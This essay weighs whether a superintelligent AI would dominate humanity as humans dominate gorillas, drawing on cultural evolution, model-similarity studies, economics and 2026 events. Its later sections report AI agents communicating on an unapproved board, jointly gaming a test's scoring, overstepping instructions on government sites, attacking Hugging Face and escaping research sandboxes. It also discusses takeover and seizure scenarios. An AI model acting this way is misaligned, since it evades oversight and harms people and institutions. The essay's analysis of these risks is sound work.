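If human power comes mostly from accumulated culture, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still lack what made people powerful. That would weaken the analogy with human dominance. But AI systems might also accumulate a culture, perhaps better than people do. In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) considers both possibilities and concludes that people have less to fear than Bostrom suggests.

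### Levy's case for optimism

Levy expects machines to become much more intelligent than people this century. He doubts that this would give them control over people's fate, because he thinks intelligence explains only part of human success. He calls the opposing view the "Martian model", after the novel and film in which a stranded astronaut survives by reasoning his way through a series of problems. By intelligence he means the problem-solving ability that people owe to their brains, which he considers not much more impressive than a gorilla's or a baboon's. Much of his evidence comes from the stranded explorers and from children who copy inefficient ways of using a rake. He adds that people's intellectual powers have grown enormously in the last 50,000 years, while their intelligence has probably changed far less since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

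The comparison with gorillas is too strong, since individual humans are probably much better reasoners than other apes. Levy also concedes that a competitor can win by different means, as people outcompete birds without learning to fly. A machine might dominate through intelligence even if humans did not dominate that way. Levy's evidence removes one reason to expect machines to do this, but gives little reason to think they will not.

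Levy does give some reasons to think that machines would need culture too. Scientists tend to look for evidence that supports their own theories, but their rivals look for evidence against them, so the group tests ideas better than any one member would. Engineers could try to build a machine without this bias, but Levy suspects that a group of stubborn advocates may search further than a group of neutral judges. He also doubts that faster processors would remove the need for mental shortcuts, because almost anything can be relevant to a decision. Someone choosing a restaurant could consider the price, the distance, the weather and endless other factors. A superintelligence would probably have such limits too, but they could still be far above human ones.

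The larger problem is that today's language models start with some culture, because they learn from human writing. Levy allowed that an AI could read our digitised books and journals and so combine most of our culture with greater intelligence. But he thought this would give it a lasting advantage only if the world stopped changing, because otherwise its knowledge would go out of date. Developers can largely avoid that by training new models on newer text and letting them search the web. Levy's other reservation has held up better. He thought some practical skill may be impossible to put fully into words, so an AI might need a suitable body to acquire it.

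Intelligence and culture also work together. *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (2025) simulated populations that invented things by combining items. Populations built the most inventions when they had both general knowledge about the items and the ability to learn from one another. A machine that understood more might therefore get more out of the same culture.

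Levy sees no obstacle in principle to AIs developing a culture of their own. He suggests they could adjust whom they copy, or simulate many cultural variants and keep the successful ones. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) describes a small version of this. Simulated agents play a game in which they combine elements to discover new ones, up to a total of 720. A language model guides a search for the best rules about which memories the agents should share. The score is the number of different elements the agents have discovered as a group.

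Levy's optimism therefore also depends on the claim that AIs with a culture would want to keep people around. He argues that groups reason better when their members disagree, and that human culture would be a convenient source of disagreement. If so, AIs would have a reason to let people flourish and keep thinking for themselves.

### Patel's case and Henrich's reservations

The cultural account weakens the comparison for a single isolated machine but could strengthen it for a large population of machines. Patel put this case to Henrich in their interview, referring to future AIs that could do anything a person can do on a computer. People spend about two decades learning from their elders, and most of what they know is lost when they die. An AI's owner could copy it along with everything it had learned. AIs could exchange their internal states instead of words, draw on everything people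 have written, and grow in number as long as someone supplied the hardware. Patel suggested that people would then be in the position of the isolated Tasmanians.

He extended the idea to whole organisations. A successful company can't easily reproduce its culture elsewhere, and often loses it as staff leave. If the staff were AIs, the owner could make a thousand copies of the team and give each copy a different engineering problem.

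In Henrich's model, small populations forget difficult techniques because skill is lost in copying. Exact copying would prevent that loss, and better communication should help too. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) models how much a population learns over generations when its members can pass on only limited information. The population's performance changes smoothly, though not linearly, with its members' capacity to communicate, so the model gives no reason to expect a sudden jump when communication passes some critical level.

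Henrich saw great potential in Patel's idea and said he had no strong opinions about it, but he worried about what such a population might lose. Many innovations begin as copying errors, and others come from chance meetings. He pointed to a study that tracked phones in Silicon Valley and found that companies cited each other's patents more often when their employees went to the same coffee shops. Wars, pandemics and economic crises also force people to try new things, so a uniform population that met few shocks might stagnate. A team copied too exactly might keep habits that no longer suited its circumstances. Henrich was also unsure that an AI would have thought of some of the most important social changes, such as the small monogamous families that he credits to one branch of Christianity.

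Errors would be easy to reintroduce, since language models already choose their words partly at random. Patel pointed out that their false statements, which people usually treat as a defect, resemble creativity. But most errors make things worse, so a population needs some way to recognise the few that help. Chance meetings matter to people partly because each person can meet so few others, and an AI that could search everyone's notes would depend on them less. Complete sharing has a drawback, since Derex and Boyd's groups did best when they were only partly connected, but the AIs' owners could divide them into separate groups. Henrich said that keeping many different variants could solve the problem of copying too exactly. AIs that worked in the outside world would also meet many of the same shocks as people. Henrich's reservations are good advice about how to organise a population of AIs,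 but they don't set a fixed limit on what it could achieve.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Members of a population can share only what one of them has discovered. The forum post *Limits to Learning* argues that discovery is slow for any mind, because most new ideas fail and thinking alone doesn't reveal which will work. Engineers, for example, reached the Moon only after many rocket failures. The post also cites the scaling laws, which describe how a language model's performance improves with its size and the amount of training data. Making the model larger without adding data brings diminishing returns. The author infers that a machine attempting something unprecedented, such as taking over the world, would almost certainly fail at first, probably conspicuously.

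The post overstates its case when it puts the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees at "small to none". Its argument about trials doesn't depend on that claim, but the argument neglects how much good planning can reduce the number of trials. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 plants contains a poison that takes a month to make an animal ill. Testing the plants one at a time could take more than 80 years. A faster method is to give each plant a ten-digit binary number and set up ten groups of animals. The first group eats a mixture of all the plants whose first digit is 1, the second eats all those whose second digit is 1, and so on. After a month, the pattern of healthy and sick groups identifies the poisonous plant. This method still takes a month, and it requires animals, plants and somewhere to keep them.

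Trials take much less time and money in some fields. The post makes an exception for Go, where AlphaGo Zero got almost unlimited data by playing against itself. Programming and much of mathematics are similar because a computer can check many of the answers. AI research is partly like this, since its experiments run on computers, but the largest can take months and cost a lot. Trials in farming and medicine are much slower. A population of AIs could therefore accumulate knowledge very quickly in some fields but stay close to the human pace in others.

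*Limits to Learning* argues that a single AI could not threaten humanity but a group could. If people let AIs run part of the economy, the AIs could develop a separate culture that people cannot understand. The AIs would be easy to copy, and people might come to depend on them too much to remove them.

### Ten thousand copies

The value of a large population depends on how much its members differ. As an illustration, suppose that 10,000 AIs attempt the same problem and all adopt the best solution. If the quality of the attempts follows a normal distribution and the attempts are independent, the best will be about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean on average. Copies of the same model, however, will tend to have the same good and bad ideas. If any two attempts have a correlation of ρ, part of each attempt's quality is common to all of them, and only the rest can make one stand out. The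 expected gain is then

$$3.85\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

| Correlation between attempts | Gain from the best of 10,000 | Independent attempts with the same gain |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3.85 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | About 190 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 5 or 6 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | Fewer than 2 |

If the copies' attempts have a correlation of 0.9, the best of a million would be expected to exceed the average by only about 1.54 standard deviations, roughly the same as the best of ten independent attempts. Adding copies that think alike is therefore a very inefficient way to get new ideas.

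But the calculation covers only the benefit of making more attempts. If the average AI attempt were already better than the best of 10,000 human attempts, identical copies would still beat people. Copies can also divide a large project into 10,000 different tasks, which doesn't require them to disagree. And their owner could lower the correlation by giving each copy a different starting idea.

### How alike AI models are

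Nobody has measured this correlation for attempts at invention, but several studies have compared models' answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each language model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored similarity in meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the responses compared it to a river.

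Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores lack a fair baseline. Two responses to the same request will share a topic and a format even if they express different ideas. When the researchers compared such pairs, the typical similarity was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 15 newer models, 80% of the metaphors about time included a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a human sample for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that AI had written most of the answers.

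They also found that simple changes to the request made the responses more varied. Asking for something startling, or for a metaphor that other models would not choose, reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. The number of different ideas did not clearly rise. This suggests that the owner of many copies could easily make them less uniform, but perhaps not by much.

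Shared mistakes are more worrying for a population that needs to correct itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both answered correctly would then count as sharing an error.

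*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how this can affect a group decision. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Weaker models' votes counted as much as stronger models' votes, so shared errors may not fully explain the result. Either way, the group had no reliable way to identify the correct answers its members produced.

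The highest published correlation between different models' errors is weak evidence that the models think alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from three companies to forecast 568 events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Spiro measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Because all the forecasters face the same outcomes, their errors will correlate even if they think independently. If half the events happen, two forecasters who independently pick random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, will have errors that correlate at 0.86. The models Spiro tested are also now old.

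### Whether AIs would need people

Suppose that Levy is right that a uniform population of AIs would benefit from people's different views. How much it would benefit depends on how far behind people are. Imagine that an AI and a person estimate the same quantity, with independent errors that average zero. If their errors have standard deviations *a* and *h*, the best weighted average of the two estimates reduces the AI's error variance by this fraction:

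$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+h^2}$$

If an AI and a person are equally accurate and their errors are independent, consulting the person halves the variance of the AI's error. If the person's errors are ten times as large, the variance falls by only 1%, and a correlation of 0.1 between the AI's errors and the person's would remove even that benefit.

Human judgement may still be very valuable. In Spiro's study, a human community's combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models. But AIs that were far better than people at everything would have little reason to consult them for their judgement. Levy partly recognises this when he says that human culture would be more useful to AIs if people did not fall too far behind. He expects people to keep up by adopting the AIs' innovations, as rival human groups have often adopted each other's.

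That requires people to have access to the innovations and to understand them, which may not always be possible. *GlossoGen* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents invented languages to communicate with one another, and warns that such a language could emerge that people cannot monitor.

AIs could also get different views without keeping many people around, by using the human writing they already have or training models in different ways. Levy admits that they might simulate diversity well enough. Valuing diversity also doesn't mean wanting its source to flourish. Plant breeders value the wild relatives of crops for their disease resistance, but they can keep the seeds in a freezer. This is the weakest part of Levy's argument, and he acknowledges that nothing in his paper is decisive.

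### What groups of agents have accumulated so far

AI systems have cumulative culture only if new agents start from what earlier ones left behind and get further than they could have on their own with the same total computing power. This also has to continue over many generations without people choosing what to pass on. A group of AIs can solve a problem together without meeting these conditions. Cumulative culture is hard to test for in language models because they may recall something from their training, so the test has to involve knowledge that is new to them.

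*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) describes an experiment in which groups of small models solved mathematics problems, checked one another's answers, and stored the ones that passed in a shared memory. The models then trained on these answers. Their scores rose by an average of 8.8 to 18.9 points, depending on the comparison, and the gains kept growing over several rounds. Checking contributed the most, which fits the idea that a population needs to recognise its useful variations. The groups did accumulate improvements within this narrow task, but they were catching up with larger models rather than discovering new mathematics.

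*TerraLingua* (2026) placed agents in a simulated world where they could make artifacts and leave them for others. The agents extended earlier artifacts, formed institutions and developed rules, but only when scarcity, limits on their thinking and shared artifacts reinforced one another. Otherwise, their societies collapsed or stopped developing. The researchers conclude that scale, intelligence or creativity alone does not produce cumulative culture, which supports Levy's doubts about intelligence without culture. The experiment also means that researchers can create the right conditions on purpose.

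In *GlossoGen*, only sufficiently strong models could invent a language, but some of the languages passed to new agents, including weaker ones that could not have invented them. This resembles the bumblebees that learned to open a box they could not have opened by themselves, except that the agents, not the researchers, invented what they passed on. *GlossoGen* describes this as the "requisite ingredients" for cumulative culture, but the results do not show that the languages would keep improving from one generation to the next.

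Agents have also begun to share work outside such experiments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 and found that about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* also reports more than 70,000 messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes joint research efforts that lasted several days and aimed to deceive a test's scoring system. The agents clearly built on one another's work without anyone asking them to, but OpenAI investigated only a week of activity, which is far too short to show open-ended accumulation.

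The clearest link between successive generations of AI is in the companies that build them, where AI now does some of the research and engineering. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing this work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. The company says its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard way to measure this, and that using AI to rate AI's work can introduce errors.

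If Claude's discoveries improve the next version of Claude, which then makes further discoveries, knowledge is accumulating across generations of AI. For now, it accumulates in a company where people and AI work together, so it is not a separate AI culture. A fully autonomous system would identify a problem, work out a solution, test it and put it into use without people. Anthropic says that Claude does not yet do this in any of the research the company measured.

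## How humans' relation to AI differs from gorillas' relation to humans

Anthropic's researchers can change how they train the next version of Claude, or decide not to train it. Gorillas never had such a choice about humans. People also keep AI running, can use it for their own purposes, can bargain with it, and may be able to understand anything it understands. Each of these differences weakens the dominance argument, some much more than others.

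### Making the machine

Campanella writes that the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the human lineage "by pure chance" around ten million years ago. No ape planned this or could have stopped it. AI developers, by contrast, choose what text a model learns from, which behaviour to reward and whether to release the result. Bostrom counts this as humanity's one advantage, writing that "we get to make the first move". He accepts that people could in principle build a superintelligence that protects human values, but he expects this to be difficult. He also thinks people would get only one attempt, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences.

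Giving a model the intended aims is difficult partly because developers train it by rewarding behaviour they can observe, rather than by writing the aims in directly. A model that shares their aims and one that behaves well only when it detects a test can therefore earn the same rewards. Cattle breeders selecting for docility have an easier task, because a bull can't pretend to be docile.

Bostrom's point about having a single attempt applies to a system strong enough to resist correction. With weaker systems developers get many attempts, as OpenAI did in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards. In September it paused training again. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training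 of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, and in another they posted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet, though the information in both cases was already public. The immediate trigger was a research model that exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

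OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue to pause its own systems, and no model prevented it, which is good evidence that a maker has power over its AI. But both pauses came only after agents had taken unauthorised actions, including a cyberattack in July on the AI company Hugging Face.

Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape from isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route out that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system.

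OpenAI expects to pause again. But a pause binds only the company that calls it, and President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Humans also have the most power to stop or retrain an AI while it is weak, before the dominance argument applies to it.

### What keeps AI running

Humans have never needed gorillas, but AI needs people to mine metals, make chips, run power stations and replace broken servers. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, an AI that invents a better chip still needs a factory to make it.

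How long this lasts depends on how much of the work machines learn to do. Suppose that keeping data centres supplied indefinitely takes 1,000 different jobs, and that machines can do each job with probability *q*, independently of the others. AI can manage without people only if machines can do all of them, and the probability of that is

$$q^{1000}$$

If *q* is 99%, this is about 1 in 23,000. At 99.9% it is 37%, and at 99.99% it is 90%. AI could therefore need people until automation is almost complete, and then stop needing them quite suddenly. Real jobs are not independent. A robot with human dexterity could take over hundreds at once, which would make the change even more sudden. The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to begin improving itself rapidly within about ten years, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply concedes that AI faces more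 barriers where companies must build robots and refit factories, but the group expects AI's own help to make these barriers surmountable.

A group can have little power over the people who depend on it. In the 1780s, a few tens of thousands of white colonists in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, lived off the labour of nearly half a million enslaved people. The colonists could not have run their plantations without them, but dominated them for about a century, until the revolution that began in 1791. Enslaved people could exploit this dependence only when enough of them acted together.

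People would find it hard to cut off an AI, because it would need only some of them to cooperate. Cortés relied on local allies for almost his entire army and still ended up ruling them. An AI that earned money online could pay one electricity supplier if another refused, without telling either what the electricity was for. Cutting it off would also do people more harm as hospitals, banks and power grids came to rely on it. The AI could also run for a while on existing hardware. If a tenth of its working chips failed each year, half would still work after about six and a half years, although the power stations would need fuel and repairs much sooner.

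### People with AI of their own

People can use AI as a tool, whereas gorillas cannot use humans as one. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), rests partly on this difference. They argue that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and that people owe theirs to technology. They reject the idea of a scale of intelligence that ranks species and on which AI is about to pass humans. Modern people differ little biologically from their ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate, so they are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think AI should be compared with people who have AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent.

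They make an exception for fields where speed decides the outcome. In chess, for example, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program. They expect few fields to be like this and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people with simple tools at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They do not find experiments that ask people to give a £20 bonus to charity conclusive, because people often donate anyway. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, predicts that the evidence will refute both claims. Spiro did find that a community of human forecasters beat three models, but those models are now old.

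The AI Futures Project answers Narayanan and Kapoor with a joke from a 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues: a person standing on a train is, in some sense, larger than the person or the train alone, but that doesn't make people as big as trains. The comparison is slightly unfair because Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with power, and a train driver does command the train's power. But drivers have that power only because trains go where drivers send them. An AI with its own aims would add to its user's power only while their aims matched. Similarly, Egypt's sultans gained power by buying enslaved soldiers, the Mamluks, but in 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and took over the country for more than 250 years.

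Even an obedient AI may leave its user with little to do. Suppose a person reviews an AI's decisions, correcting half of its mistakes but also wrongly overruling 1% of its correct decisions. If the AI alone is right 90% of the time, the pair is right 94% of the time. If the AI improves to 99%, the pair is right only 98.5% of the time, so the review makes results slightly worse, and a firm that wants good results will stop asking for it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to expect chief executives to hand most of their big decisions to AI, and questions whether such a technology should be called normal. The executives would still formally be in charge, much like the rulers with AI advisers that Kokotajlo imagines.

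Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, but think people can stop capability from turning into dangerous power. They recommend giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and shutting it down automatically when it crosses a limit. People could then control an AI without making it share their values, and the *Guide* says such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They expect companies to adopt these measures mostly for commercial reasons, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using.

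OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports part of this. The company stopped training its most capable models after a research model reached the internet without permission, and it used AI agents to find the holes in its own defences. But those agents found several ways out, which suggests that control is not easy. The *Guide* also says that risks arise when people deploy AI, not while they develop it. But the Hugging Face attack began in a test and the September escape in a research environment, before any customer could have refused to buy the system responsible.

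### Trade, contracts and threats

People often argue that a powerful AI would not trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of AI Impacts, argues that ants could do work worth paying for, but humans don't trade with them because we cannot tell them what we want done or promise to pay them for it. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar. She guesses that for $5, less than a human cleaner would charge, the colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria. Ants could also work inside pipes and walls that people can't reach, and people could not get any of this work by force.

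People cooperate with some wild animals that they can signal to. The greater honeyguide, an African bird, leads people to bees' nests and eats the wax they leave behind. In 2016 Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues found that the traditional call of Yao honey hunters in Mozambique gave a 54% chance of finding a nest this way, compared with 16% for other sounds. But the partnership has faded in parts of Africa where people now buy sugar or keep bees.

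Grace thinks that humans ignore ants because they can't talk to them, and that this reason cannot apply to AI, which can already talk to people. Even an unskilled person could be useful to AI by agreeing to move out of its way. She concedes that ants can do things people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can. People would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people.

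In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose supporting such trade by giving AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue. They argue that without these rights, an AI and people with conflicting goals each have reason to act first, the AI by attacking and the people by switching it off. Regular trade would give both sides benefits that they would lose by fighting.

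The principle of comparative advantage appears to support this idea, because it shows that people can trade profitably with someone who is better at everything. Suppose that in a day an AI can make 1,000 chips or 100 tables, while a person can make one chip or two tables. Each table the AI makes means ten fewer chips. If it instead buys two tables a day from the person for five chips each, it ends up with ten more chips than if it had made the tables itself, and the person gets ten chips instead of one.

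This assumes that the AI leaves the person alone. Yudkowsky has objected that the principle does not make trading with people more profitable than killing them and taking what they have. If the land that feeds and houses the person could power machines that make 50 chips a day, the AI gains 10 chips a day by trading and 50 by taking the land. It would choose trade only if seizing the land used up more than 40 of those 50 chips. Horses could still pull a plough when tractors and lorries arrived, but the machines did the work for less than it cost to keep a horse, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about three million by 1960.

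If AIs valued people's different opinions, as Levy suggests, they would gain more from trading with people. Laws and threats would instead give AIs more to lose from seizing what they want. The game of chicken shows that a less clever party can deter a cleverer one, so people who had visibly committed themselves to cutting off a data centre's power might deter an AI that reasoned much better than they did, but only while they controlled the power supply. Similarly, contracts would protect people only if somebody could enforce a court's judgment against the AI.

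### Whether anything is beyond human understanding

Gorillas cannot understand why their forests are disappearing. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people will never be in that position, because they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He draws on the theory of computation, which shows that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another one can, given enough time and memory. A laptop therefore differs from a supercomputer only in speed and memory. Deutsch thinks human minds are universal in the same way with respect to explanations. If he is right, a better mind could only be faster or hold more, and people can improve their own speed and memory with technology.

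If he is right, the divide between people and gorillas has no equivalent between people and anything more intelligent. This would support the commenter who thinks that a species either accumulates culture or doesn't. But a person could follow every step of an AI's computations with a pencil without understanding what they were about. "Enough time" could also be very long, since checking a trillion steps at one step a second would take nearly 32,000 years.

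Speed alone might be enough for an AI to win a contest with humans. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* imagines being awake only one day a month while everyone else lives normally, and expects to be completely overwhelmed after a few such days. AIs that thought 30 times as fast as people would put everyone in roughly this position if they ran much of the world and their work did not have to wait for slow experiments. They would also have advantages in memory and numbers, since an AI, unlike an experienced engineer, could be copied 10,000 times.

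*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that strong superiority in one or two respects may be enough for a decisive advantage, and cites the conquistadors as an example. This is a good reply to anyone reassured by Deutsch's argument. The Mexica were as capable as the Spanish of understanding steel, cavalry and smallpox, but they had only two years to do so, while the Japanese had several decades after 1853 and were able to catch up.

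### How much each difference removes

The fact that people make AI weakens the dominance argument most. It does not show that a superintelligence would be weak, so premise 3 could still be true. But developers can try to build a machine that cares about people, and they can refuse to build one they don't know how to control. So even if a superintelligence would be in charge, what happened to gorillas is a poor guide to what would happen to people. Making AI helps people much less if developers cannot tell which kind of machine they have built, or if competition keeps them from waiting until they can.

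Today's AI needs people to run its power stations, so the argument's conclusion that AI would control humanity's fate does not hold for it. That dependence is temporary, though, and could end with little warning.

People benefit from a powerful tool only if it does what they want, so the advantage of being able to use AI depends mostly on how well they make and control it. The ability to use AI would matter more if Narayanan and Kapoor were right that people with AI will always keep up with AI working alone.

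Humans' ability to trade with an AI weakens the analogy less than some other differences do, because if an AI spared people for their usefulness, their survival would still depend on what it needed. Humans' capacity for universal understanding weakens it least, since every conquered people had that capacity too.
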